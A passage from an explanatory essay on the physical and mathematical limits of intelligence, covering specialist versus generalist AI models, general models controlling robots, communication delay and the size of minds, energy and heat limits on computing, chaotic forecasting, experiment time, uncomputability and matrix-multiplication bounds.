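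*The interplay between domain specialization and model size* (2025) compared the two at equal compute by further training copies of general models, in four sizes from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on legal, medical, accounting or general text. According to *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), the specialised models did better in their own domains at every size, and their advantage grew with size. The test only measured how well the models predicted answers to multiple-choice questions, not whether they could give good legal advice. All the specialised models also began as general ones, so the result supports specialising after general training rather than in place of it.

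Starting from a general model is particularly useful when data are scarce. Longpre and colleagues compared building a single-language model from a multilingual one with training it from scratch. Starting from the multilingual model worked better for training runs of up to about 144 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Training from scratch overtook it between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. This comparison doesn't count the training of the multilingual model, which is reasonable if someone else has already published that model.

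Ding and colleagues trained four specialists and one model that went through all four stages, with roughly as much total training for the one model as for the four specialists combined. After its mathematics refresher, the one model was within 1.7 points of every specialist in the specialist's own domain.

AlphaFold shows that a specialist can be superb, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because nobody built a generalist with the same budget and protein data to compare it with. Goldfeder and colleagues also allow for a generalist that matches the specialist by specialising internally, for example by sending each question to a separate part of the network. That is a large concession, because a system that predicts protein structures with one part and folds laundry with another still achieves goals in both domains, and the goal-based definition doesn't depend on how the system is organised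 inside.

### General models in a robot's body

Specialised models have long done the work of controlling robots, but general models are beginning to do some of it. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, briefly ranked first on the robot-control benchmark RoboDojo, ahead of models built for robots. Astra specified the exact positions for the robot's gripper itself, whereas earlier general models mostly gave high-level instructions to a specialised model.

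Astra's lead depended on the choice of tasks. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* explains that the best specialists were better at precise movements, such as putting tubes in a rack. Astra was better at tasks that also required knowledge, such as how to arrange number tiles to make the largest number. If a couple more of the 42 tasks had required precision, a specialist might have come first.

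In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested nine general language models on a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts at ten household and industrial tasks. All nine models got full marks for navigating a warehouse, but none got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in total. The robot's fingers were the problem, and the models lifted boxes only by pressing them between its palms.

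The test included no specialised robot models, so it can't show whether they are better than general models. But it shows that a model trained mainly on text and images can do a good deal of physical work after a few practice runs. This would be surprising if abilities mostly competed with one another.

### Skills that multiply

A robot that can find the washing machine but can't pick up clothes can't do the laundry. Its skills are what economists call complements, meaning that more of one makes the others more valuable. Suppose the robot always finds the machine, picks up the clothes 5 percent of the time, and loads them correctly 80 percent of the time when it has picked them up. It finishes the job on 1 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 4 percent of its attempts. Perfect loading would raise this only to 5 percent, while doubling its success at picking up clothes would raise it to 8 percent.

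When skills are complements, a loss in one domain can be worth accepting. If a project needs two skills with success rates of 90 and 20 percent, it succeeds 18 percent of the time. Training that changed these rates to 80 and 40 percent would raise the project's success rate to 32 percent, although scores on a benchmark for the first skill would fall.

However, a system doesn't need to contain every skill it uses. A club player with Stockfish on her phone could beat the world's best human player without practicing any more chess. Generalists can also use specialist tools, which reduces the trade-off because training the tool doesn't overwrite anything in the generalist.

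Robots already work like this. In the humanoid test, a separate controller kept the robot balanced while the language model selected its actions. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise an already trained controller. Epoch AI notes that the robot maker Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models for jobs such as working out what needs doing.

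Better tools can help as much as a better model. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which GPT-6 Astra used robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, and the median attempt took 16.6 minutes. New controls let it adjust the speed and send several commands at once. It then succeeded in all 10 attempts, with a median time of 4 minutes, and the average AI cost per attempt fell from $164 to $13.

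A capable generalist can also make some of its own tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra, when playing unfamiliar games, built custom tools and invented a compact notation to keep track of objects and rules. A system that can do this can start without some specialist skills, as long as it recognises which ones are missing.

Tools also have to be fast enough for the job. Astra paused for seconds at a time to work out a robot's next movement. A falling robot has to correct its balance faster than that, so the part that keeps it upright has to act without input from Astra.

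## Communication delay as a limit on the size and speed of a mind

A falling robot can't wait for a distant computer to tell it how to move. Delay also matters inside a mind, because one part often needs a result from another before it can continue. This suggests an argument that physics limits how large and fast a mind can be:

1. No signal travels faster than light.
2. The parts of a unified mind have to exchange results about once per processing step.
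3. So a faster mind has to be smaller, and a larger mind has to be slower.

The light-speed limit on signals is among the best-tested facts in physics, but the argument also depends on the claim that the parts of a mind have to exchange results at every step, which is much less certain.

### The largest synchronised sphere

Anders Sandberg, who studies the physical limits of computing, works out the maximum size in *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* A Jupiter brain is a hypothetical computer as big as a planet. Suppose it is a sphere of radius R. A signal from one side to the other travels a distance of 2R, so it takes at least 2R/c, where c is the speed of light. This travel time is the latency. The cycle time, t, is how long one local processing step takes. If a signal has to cross the sphere within one cycle, then

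R < tc/2

If one side has to send a request and wait for the reply, the signal crosses twice and the limit falls to tc/4.

| Cycle time | Cycles per second | Largest radius | Largest radius with a reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 femtosecond | 10^15 | 0.15 micrometres | 0.075 micrometres |
| 1 nanosecond | 1 billion | 15 cm | 7.5 cm |
| 1 millisecond | 1,000 | 150 km | 75 km |
| 0.04 seconds | 25 | 6,000 km | 3,000 km |

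A computer with femtosecond cycles would have to be smaller than most bacteria, while one nearly the size of the Earth could run at only 25 cycles per second. These figures assume the worst case, in which a signal must cross the computer's full diameter in each cycle. Two points picked at random in a sphere are on average only about half a diameter apart.

Sandberg compares systems by the ratio of latency to cycle time. Signals in the human brain take between a few milliseconds and 100 milliseconds to arrive, and neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, so the ratio is between 0.1 and 10. For a computer chip with a nanosecond cycle, the ratio is about 0.3 if signals travel at a tenth of the speed of light. Both are therefore close to the size at which their parts would spend most of their time waiting for signals.

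Communication delay still limits a mind built from smaller components, even though they can run faster. A component's cycle can't be shorter than the time a signal takes to cross it. At that maximum speed, a synchronised region can contain only one component. Running the components a thousand times slower allows a synchronised sphere with a radius of 500 component widths, which contains about 500 million components.

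Communication delay would allow a mind like ours to be much larger than a human brain. The human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds. Sandberg (1999) calculates in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* that a human-like mind running at normal speed, on hardware that sends signals at light speed, could extend 30,000 km before delays slowed it down. By the same reasoning, a mind a million times faster could still be 30 metres across, about 200 times the length of a human brain and 8 million times its volume.

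### Wiring in brains

Brains run into delays at a much smaller size, because even fast nerve signals travel at only about 100 metres per second. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, a signal takes more than 100 times longer to cross an elephant's brain than a honeybee's. As a result, the elephant can rely less on its reflexes and has to use some of its brainpower to plan each step.

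In most mammals, larger brains have larger nerve cells that sit further apart, so the axons, the fibres that carry signals between cells, have to be longer. Thicker axons carry signals faster, which makes up for some of the extra distance, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and speeds up its signals by only about 40 percent. At that rate, an axon has to be four times as thick to carry signals twice as fast. If a brain doubled in length, width and height, and every axon thickened enough to keep its delay the same, each axon would take up 32 times as much space, but the brain would have only eight times the volume.

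In larger brains, axons are thicker, but not by enough to prevent longer delays. Even so, white matter, which consists of axons, increases faster with brain size than the grey matter that does most of the computing. Larger brains also reduce the wiring they need by grouping cells with similar functions into modules, with few long connections between them. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi argues that this specialisation, which people used to take as a sign of intelligence, is mostly a way of coping with size.

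Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, and primates have kept theirs fairly small. Neurons are hardly larger in primate species with bigger brains, so doubling the mass of a primate brain roughly doubles its number of neurons, while doubling the mass of a rodent brain adds only 60 percent. A rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a 45-kilogram brain.

Axons can't shrink indefinitely. They produce signals using ion channels, tiny valves that heat sometimes opens at random. A thick axon has enough channels for these random openings to average out, but in an axon thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometres, a single one can set off a false signal. The thinnest axons in the brain probably produce about six false signals per second, and slightly thinner ones would produce over 100.

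Some evidence suggests that delays affect human intelligence. One brain-imaging study found that people with more direct routes between brain areas tended to have higher IQs. Another, of only 29 people, found that those whose brain areas communicated fastest had the best working memory. Both findings are correlations. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin, whose team calculated the minimum width of axons, doubts that brain function has a hard limit like the speed of light and expects diminishing returns instead.

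### A planet made mostly of cables

Sandberg's 1999 paper describes a Jupiter brain called Zeus, a nearly solid sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 km. Its circuits switch in about a picosecond, the time light takes to travel 0.3 mm. Sandberg therefore divides the machine into nodes 0.3 mm across, each small enough for its parts to stay synchronized.

Each node has 100 links. On average, one goes to a distant part of the sphere and the rest go to neighbours. A long link is about 0.1 micrometres thick and averages 12,000 km in length, so its volume is about 1.2 × 10^−7 cubic metres. Two nodes share each link, so the long links take up 6 × 10^−8 cubic metres per node, about 2,200 times the 2.7 × 10^−11 cubic metres of the node itself. Sandberg puts the nodes in a layer 1,350 metres thick at the surface and fills the interior with links, much as the human cortex surrounds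 the brain's white matter.

These figures are consistent with one another, but not with the number of nodes in the paper's appendix. The appendix gives 5 × 10^37, but a layer of that thickness has room for only about 5 × 10^28 nodes of the stated size. The paper's estimate of Zeus's processing power is therefore about a billion times too high for the design it describes. The share of the volume taken up by links is still right, because the volumes of nodes and links are both proportional to the number of nodes.

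The links take up so much space mainly because the sphere is so large. A bigger sphere needs longer links and more of them, so with the same design, links would fill only half of a sphere with a radius of 4 km. The share also depends on how many distant connections the nodes need. If only one node in a thousand had a long link, links would fill about 69 percent of Zeus.

Even with all this cabling, Zeus is far from synchronised, because a node has to wait about 40 billion of its own processing steps for a message from a distant node. Shrinking a computer doesn't reduce the number of steps spent waiting if its parts speed up by a larger factor. Another of Sandberg's designs, a 100-kilometre sphere of nuclear matter, computes at the speed of nuclear reactions, and a signal takes roughly 10^20 steps to cross it.

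### How often the parts need to exchange results

Whether Zeus would be one mind or a huge number of tiny ones depends on how much its nodes can do between messages. Suppose a computer with a radius of 6,000 km has a job that takes a billion steps of one nanosecond each. Every so often it has to stop and wait 0.04 seconds for a result from the far side.

| Steps between exchanges | Number of exchanges | Total time |
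| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 billion | 463 days |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 41 seconds |
| 40 million | 25 | 2 seconds |
| 1 billion | 1 | 1.04 seconds |

The argument assumes that the parts exchange results at every step, which would make a planet-sized mind extremely slow. If the parts can run independently for 40 million steps between exchanges, the mind spends only half its time waiting, and with longer intervals the delay hardly matters.

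Many useful jobs require little communication between processors. A search for a new drug can divide the candidate molecules among a million processors, each of which needs to report only if it finds a promising one. Copies of an AI agent need even less contact, because they start with the same knowledge and can each take on a separate project.

The human mind also works with infrequent exchanges between its parts. Sandberg points out that fast, low-level systems in the brain handle most perception and behaviour by themselves, while slower systems become involved when needed. We become conscious of some of our own actions several hundred milliseconds after the brain has started them, yet we experience ourselves as a single mind. So do people who have lost the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. Sandberg suggests that a mind with more levels could be much larger than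 ours without losing its unity, because its highest levels would be slow but the faster ones would handle urgent work.

*The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to still larger systems. A Dyson Mind is a hypothetical intelligence that runs on a swarm of machines around a star or black hole and takes its energy from there. Messages would take about 10 minutes around a star like the Sun, and could take from days to several years around the giant black hole at the centre of a galaxy. Curtis and colleagues argue that these delays may matter more than the energy supply in determining whether such a system is one coherent mind or a loose federation.

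They advise the builder of a Dyson Mind to "map locally, reduce rarely". Each region does as much work as it can with nearby machines, and the regions combine their results only when they have to. The system would think at several speeds, with slow layers setting the goals of faster ones. They suggest that, with the right organisation, even a coherent mind may have no size limit. These ideas came from a two-day discussion among about 25 people, so they are evidence that informed people find such a design plausible, but not that it would work.

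A federation may also stop working toward common goals. Curtis and colleagues describe an incoherent Dyson Mind as more like an ecosystem, in which some parts cooperate and others compete. Parts that go years without contact could easily end up with conflicting plans, and if they keep undoing each other's work, the system will achieve little, however much computing power it has.

In experiments with teams of AI agents, the agents lose time mainly by reading one another's messages, and the speed of light hardly matters. If every agent talks to every other, 8 agents form 28 communicating pairs and 128 agents form 8,128. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that a more structured arrangement can keep the overhead of such unstructured communication under control. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes a system whose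 agents coordinate through a shared medium instead of sending messages to each other. The system continued to improve up to 128 agents and kept working when some were lost partway through a task. It also did better than teams in which every pair exchanged messages, while using less compute.

### Problems that can't be split

Some jobs do need constant exchange. A thousand people can search a thousand rooms for a lost key at once, but they can't follow a trail of a thousand clues any faster than one person can if each clue reveals only where to find the next. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) calls such problems inherently serial. It includes many problems in mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and sequential decision-making, because each step depends on the result of the one before.

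Even a small serial part limits the benefit of a larger system. By Amdahl's law, if a share s of a job has to happen in sequence and n processors divide the rest evenly, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If 5 percent of a job is serial, 100 processors finish it about 17 times faster than one, and no number of processors can finish it more than 20 times faster.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that whether a team of AI agents outperforms a single agent depends on the task. On web navigation, where agents can explore many pages at once, a decentralised team did 9.2 percent better than a single agent. On planning tasks, where each step had to be consistent with the earlier ones, every kind of team did between 39 and 70 percent worse. The teams had a fixed computing budget, so coordination left less for planning. Adding agents also tended to make results worse when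 a single agent already got more than about 45 percent of a task right.

Geometry limits the gain even on problems that divide perfectly. A component can affect an answer due in time t only if a signal from it can arrive by then. In three dimensions, the number of components close enough grows at most as t³, while the information that can cross the surface around them each second grows only as t². Doubling the time therefore lets up to eight times as many components contribute, but allows only four times the flow of information into the region.

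*Realizable Circuit Complexity* (Prada and Mali, 2025) concludes that a parallel machine in three dimensions needs at least roughly the square root of the number of steps a job would take in sequence. A job that takes a trillion steps in sequence would still take about a million. An earlier, looser bound by Fisher, which the paper cites, would allow the time to fall to about the fourth root of the total work, or a thousand steps in this example. Both bounds ignore constant factors.

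The square-root limit is stricter because it assumes that all the data for a problem must pass through the surface at once. That is reasonable for a chip that receives a new problem from outside. But a large mind would already have its memories spread throughout its volume, so Fisher's bound probably fits it better. Under either bound, a larger machine can still do more total work if it has more time.

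### Delay in training a large model

Training large language models is a practical example, since it requires tens of thousands of chips to stay synchronized. In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculate how large a training run could get before delay made it impossible.

Training is serial in two ways. Text has to pass through the model's layers in order, and the model has to finish learning from one batch of text before it starts on the next. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat a model as a stack of L blocks. Each block needs two matrix multiplications, one after the other, on the way forward, and two more on the way back, when the system works out how to adjust its parameters. If each multiplication takes at least a time t_L, including communication between chips, then one training step takes at least 4 × L × t_L. A run on D tokens, with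 b tokens in each batch, needs D/b steps. So

minimum duration = 4 × L × t_L × D / b

If a model has 100 blocks, each multiplication has a delay of 9 microseconds and each batch contains 4 million tokens, a training step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. Three months is then enough time for about 2.2 billion steps, or 8.8 × 10^15 tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training uses compute most efficiently at about 20 tokens per parameter, so the model would have about 440 trillion parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or roughly 2 × 10^31 operations for the whole run.

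Adding chips could not push a three-month run past this limit, which was about 100,000 times the size of the largest training run when they wrote. The amount of data that chips can exchange per second would become a problem much sooner, at around 2 × 10^28 operations, but developers can partly get around this by buying more chips and cables.

The speed of light accounts for little of the 9-microsecond delay, since light travels 2.7 km in that time. About half of the delay is the shortest time in which the A100, a widely used AI chip, could complete a matrix multiplication in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's tests, and the other half allows for the network. They think engineers could reduce the total by at most a factor of ten without very different technology. A tenfold reduction would raise the limit a hundredfold, because a model that can take ten times as many steps can have ten times as many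 parameters and learn from ten times as much text. Light travels only 270 metres in 0.9 microseconds, so the size of the building could then start to matter.

The same delays limit how fast a trained model can think. If a model with 100 blocks writes one token at a time, each token has to go through 200 multiplications in a row. This takes at least 1.8 milliseconds, which limits the model to about 560 tokens per second. A thousand copies could write 560,000 tokens per second between them, but a single chain of reasoning would be no faster.

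### How much larger batches help

Larger batches would allow more training in the same number of steps. A batch is a sample that the system uses to estimate how to adjust the model, and as with a survey, a larger sample makes the estimate less noisy. But there are diminishing returns. In a simple model that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cite, the improvement from one step is

largest possible improvement / (1 + B/b)

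where B is the critical batch size. A batch of that size gets half of the largest possible improvement, one three times as large gets 75 percent, and one nine times as large gets 90 percent. Far beyond the critical size, most of the extra text is wasted.

The critical batch size grows as models improve, because the remaining errors are subtler and take more text to detect. The limit on training therefore depends on whether batches grow faster than the number of layers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's main estimate assumes that both grow at about the same rate. But the AI company DeepSeek found that the best batch size grew roughly as the cube root of training compute, which is considerably faster than that estimate assumes.

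Faster growth has a compounding effect, because a larger run can use larger batches, which make a still larger run possible. Let α be the difference between the two growth rates, so that a run with X times the compute has X^α times as many tokens per batch for each layer. Starting from a run of 3 × 10^23 operations, the limit becomes

3 × 10^23 × (2 × 10^31 / 3 × 10^23)^(1/(1 − 2α))

If α is 0, the limit is the original 2 × 10^31. DeepSeek's result implies an α of about 0.2, which raises the limit to about 3 × 10^36. A run that large would use more energy than the world uses in a year, so delay would no longer be the main obstacle.

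Later research supports a figure in between. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) cites evidence that the critical batch size grows with compute, mostly because larger runs use more text. *Power Lines* (2025) also finds that it grows with the number of training tokens, and cites a study in which it grew as the number of tokens to the power 0.47. That exponent makes α about 0.1 and gives a limit of about 2 × 10^33 operations. This limit is very uncertain, because the study measured the exponent on a model with 302 million parameters, and a model at the limit would be over ten million times larger.

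*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured how the critical batch size changes during training. The size started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off, similarly for models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained the smaller model to a slightly better result in 43 percent fewer steps by starting with small batches and enlarging them as the critical size grew. If the same saving were possible in the largest runs, it would roughly triple the limit. But the levelling off suggests that batches can't keep growing throughout a run.

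### Fast parts in a slow whole

Scientists together form a system with long internal delays. A researcher may have a new thought every second, while a paper often takes six months to reach readers. The ratio of latency to cycle time is therefore about 16 million, far outside the range Sandberg gives for the brain. Yet scientists together have worked out far more than any one of them could have, because each can do a great deal between papers.

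Communication delay limits how large a system can be while its parts stay tightly synchronised, and how fast a large system can respond as a whole. A mind spread around the Earth's orbit couldn't get a signal from one side to the other in less than about 16 minutes. But the goal-based definition of intelligence doesn't require every part of an agent to take part in every decision. A large system can leave urgent decisions to whichever part is nearest and use the whole for problems that can wait.

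Delay is a serious obstacle only for problems that are too big for one synchronised unit and too sequential to divide. Nobody knows how many important problems are like that. A synchronised unit could be up to 30,000 km across in a mind with human-like timing, or up to 30 metres across in a mind that ran a million times faster.

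## Limits from energy, unpredictability and hard problems

A superintelligent AI would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", as Genewein and colleagues put it, because physical and mathematical limits apply to every system. The physical limits include communication delay and energy use, since computers turn energy into heat. A system may also fall short because the world is too unpredictable, or because no method can solve a problem in the time available.

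### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. A bit of memory is either 0 or 1, and resetting it to 0 turns two possible states into one. By the second law of thermodynamics, the disorder that leaves the memory has to go somewhere else, as heat. The minimum is

energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, T is the absolute temperature, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin this comes to 2.87 × 10^−21 joules. One joule, about enough to lift an apple by a metre, could therefore erase 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

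Ordinary computers erase information all the time. If a computer adds 2 and 3 and keeps only the 5, it can't recover the original numbers, because 1 and 4 also add up to 5.

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that today's chips are about 6.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of three million, below the limit. The estimate assumes 8-bit arithmetic. Each operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it erases 8 bits, which the paper rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. At 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule, the limit is 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, while current chips manage about 10^13.

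Current chipmaking methods could provide only a factor of about 200 of this, and the rest would need new technology. Genewein and colleagues say computing per dollar has improved 1.5-fold per year for six decades. If energy efficiency grew at the same rate, chips would reach Landauer's limit in about 37 years.

Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, calculate a much larger gap. They estimate that a language model uses 1.8 joules per output token, which is 5 × 10^19 times the minimum energy needed to erase 12 bits, roughly the information in a token. But a model needs around 10^12 arithmetic operations to produce a token, and an ordinary chip erases bits in each one. If each operation erases 10 bits, the minimum rises to 2.9 × 10^−8 joules, and the ratio falls to about 60 million.

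The larger figure applies only to reversible computers, which keep enough information at every step to run the calculation backwards. Such a computer would keep the 2 along with the 5, so it could recover the 3. After copying out its answer, it could run in reverse to return its memory to the starting state without erasing anything. In principle, it would have to use energy only to erase the answer eventually. Davidson and colleagues therefore treat 6.5 factors of ten as a limit for conventional computing that reversible computing might exceed.

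Cooling a conventional computer helps less than it seems to. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit at 3 kelvin is a hundredth of what it is at 300 kelvin. But even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 3 kelvin to a room at 300 kelvin, which cancels the saving. Deep space is already cold, so a computer there wouldn't need a refrigerator, but cold objects radiate heat very slowly.

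### How large a computer can get before it overheats

A computer in space can get rid of heat only by radiating it. The heat it produces grows with its volume, while the heat it radiates grows with its surface area, so a large enough computer overheats. Sandberg's *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* sets the two equal for a sphere of radius R:

(4/3)πR³ × P = 4πR² × σT⁴, so R = 3σT⁴ / P

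P is the heat produced per cubic metre, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10^−8. The table uses a temperature of 3,600 kelvin, above which any molecular material melts.

| Type of computer | Heat per cubic metre | Largest radius |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Processors at 100 watts per cubic centimetre | 100 million watts | 29 cm |
| Quantum dots, which compute with single electrons | 61,787 watts | 470 m |
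| Anything that uses as much power as a human brain of the same size | 14,300 watts | 2 km |

At 300 kelvin, each radius would be about 20,000 times smaller. The brain-like computer could then be only 10 cm in radius, not much larger than a brain.

Pumping coolant through the computer helps, but the pipes take up space. By Sandberg's formula, pipes would fill more than 99 percent of the quantum-dot computer if it were a sphere with a radius of 1 km.

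A reversible computer loses less energy when it runs more slowly, much as a slow boat loses less to drag. Sandberg estimates that cutting the speed to 3 percent would cut the heat to a thousandth. The passively cooled quantum-dot computer could then have a radius of 470 km instead of 470 m. Its volume would be a billion times larger, so it would do about 30 million times more computing despite the lower speed. It would suit large jobs that aren't urgent.

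### The most a kilogram could compute

Physics also limits how much information matter can hold and how fast it can process it, whatever the design. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein showed in 1981 that a sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

2πER / (ħc ln 2) bits

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, counting all of its mass as energy, this is about 10^42 bits. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated what such a kilogram could do as a computer. According to Litowitz and colleagues, it could store about 10^31 bits and perform about 10^51 operations per second. The storage figure is far below Bekenstein's because the bound applies to any physical system, and a litre of very hot radiation doesn't come close to it.

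Hans Bremermann had made a similar estimate of speed in the 1960s. Dividing the energy in a kilogram of matter by Planck's constant gives about 10^50 bits per second.

These limits are unlikely to matter in practice, because heat becomes a problem long before a computer reaches them. If each of Lloyd's 10^51 operations per second erased one bit at room temperature, the one-litre computer would give off about 7,500 times as much power as the Sun.

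### Why a limit on computation isn't yet a limit on intelligence

A better method can get the same result with fewer operations. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply grids of numbers that needs fewer multiplications than the school method, about a quarter as many for grids of 1,024 by 1,024. A computer that switched to it could do more with the same hardware.

*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) defines intelligence as the amount of goal-directed work a system achieves per unit of information it irreversibly processes. A system could reach Landauer's limit and still become more intelligent by this measure, because the limit sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit but not how much the erasure achieves, and flipping a single bit can start a large machine.

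Davidson and colleagues estimate how much AI software could still improve by comparing AI training with human learning. They put a human lifetime of learning at 10^24 operations and assume that a future model will train on 10^29. If each operation were equally useful, the model would be 100,000 times less efficient than a person. They add 4 to 12 more factors of ten because people spend little of their lives on focused study and evolution is unlikely to have found the best possible learning method. The total is 9 to 17 factors of ten, with a midpoint of about 13.

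| Source of growth | Estimated room for growth |
| --- | --- |
| Energy efficiency of conventional chips | 3 million times |
| Energy for AI chips, using sunlight that reaches the Earth | 300,000 times |
| Further energy from capturing all of the Sun's output | 1 billion times |
| Software | 10 trillion times (10^13) |

The software figure is by far the least well supported. Landauer's limit follows from well-tested physics, but nobody has derived the best possible learning method for a real computer, so the 4 to 12 factors are largely a judgment. Davidson and colleagues also warn that diminishing returns could slow progress long before it reaches any of these limits.

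Software can't improve forever on a fixed machine, because a limited memory can hold only finitely many programs, and on any given test at least one of them gets a score that none of the others can beat. But this argument doesn't show how high the ceiling is.

### Chaos and the price of an extra day

More computing is of limited use in predicting a chaotic system, one in which small differences grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a temperature forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches 3.2°C. Then

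days of useful forecast = 2 × log₂(3.2 / initial error)

| Error in the initial measurements | Days of useful forecast |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1°C | 10 |
| 0.01°C | 16.6 |
| 0.001°C | 23.3 |
| 0.0001°C | 29.9 |

Each extra day of forecast requires measurements about 1.4 times as precise, so each tenfold improvement in precision adds 6.6 days. Forecasting a year ahead would require an initial error of no more than about 4 × 10^−55 degrees. No thermometer could measure such a small difference, and temperature has no meaning at that precision.

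The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict than this. Errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large features and then spread to the larger scales. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that measuring ever smaller features might therefore extend forecasts by less and less. If the first improvement added 5 days and each later one added half as much as the one before, all possible improvements together would add only 10 days.

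Forecasts of day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes are useful for up to about 10 days. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that cutting the errors in a forecast's starting conditions to a tenth would add up to five days, and that the ultimate limit is about two weeks. Their estimate comes from simulations and may be too low. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, until its forecasts fitted what had happened. The resulting forecasts had some skill for more than 30 days. However, finding those starting conditions required later observations, so nobody could have made the forecasts in advance.

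An agent often doesn't need a long forecast to achieve its goal. A sailor can't predict next week's gusts but can reach port by adjusting the sails as the wind changes. Chaos can even make a system easier to steer, because a small push in the right place has a large effect later. In the 1980s NASA used this sensitivity to redirect an orbiting spacecraft to a comet with very little fuel. Unpredictability is a more serious limit when an agent has to commit early, as when a farmer chooses in spring which crop to plant.

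### Experiments that take time

Sometimes an agent can learn what it needs only by waiting. A trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years, however clever its designers are. A mind that ran a million times faster than ours would have the equivalent of five million years to think while it waited for the results.

Good experimental design can greatly reduce the number of experiments and the time they take. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a certain microbe, each test takes a week, and a mixture works if it contains the right compound. Testing the compounds one by one takes about 512 weeks on average, or almost ten years. Testing a mixture of half the compounds, then half of those that remain, and so on, takes ten weeks. Another method is to number the compounds in binary and prepare ten mixtures, each containing the compounds with a 1 in a particular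 position. Testing all ten mixtures at once identifies the right compound in one week.

No intelligence could guarantee an answer with fewer than ten yes-or-no tests, because nine tests have only 512 possible sets of results. Any system would also need at least a week unless it found a faster test, such as measuring an early chemical sign that the microbe is dying. It might also use existing data or a simulation, but someone has to check new simulations against reality. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest Legg–Hutter score, provides a formal standard for how much any system can learn from given data.

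### Problems that no program can solve

Some limits on problem-solving would remain even with unlimited energy and time. The best known comes from the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for all programs.

Suppose someone had written such a program, called Tester. They could then write a second program, Contrary, that runs Tester on Contrary's own code, then runs forever if the output is "stops" and stops if the output is "runs forever". Tester is wrong about Contrary in both cases, so no such program can exist.

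Kurt Gödel had already found a related limit in mathematics. His incompleteness theorem shows that if a program can list a consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic, some true statements can't be proved from those axioms. The halting problem, which no program can solve, also helps explain why. If reliable axioms could settle whether each program stops, a computer could solve the halting problem by going through all possible proofs in order until it found the answer.

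These theorems rule out a method that always works, but people can still analyse particular programs, and engineers routinely prove that important software will finish. A time limit also removes the difficulty, because anyone can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for that long. Most practical goals have deadlines, so the more important question is usually how long an answer takes.

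### Matrix multiplication

A computer-checked proof now shows how fast the work required to multiply two matrices must grow as the matrices get larger. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying matrices accounts for much of the computation in training and running AI models. For two grids with n rows and n columns, the school method takes n³ multiplications, because the result has n² entries and each is a sum of n products.

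Strassen multiplied 2-by-2 grids with seven multiplications instead of eight. One can split a larger grid into four blocks, apply the same method to the blocks, and repeat it inside each block. For n-by-n grids, the number of multiplications grows as n^2.81. By 2024 other researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.37. The exponent can't be below 2, since the answer has n² entries, and many expected 2 to be achievable.

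In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that brings the exponent for matrix multiplication as close as we like to 9/4. In November it published a proof that no method can get below 9/4. According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), any arithmetic procedure for multiplying two n-by-n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions and subtractions aren't counted. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, but that version covers only procedures that don't use division.

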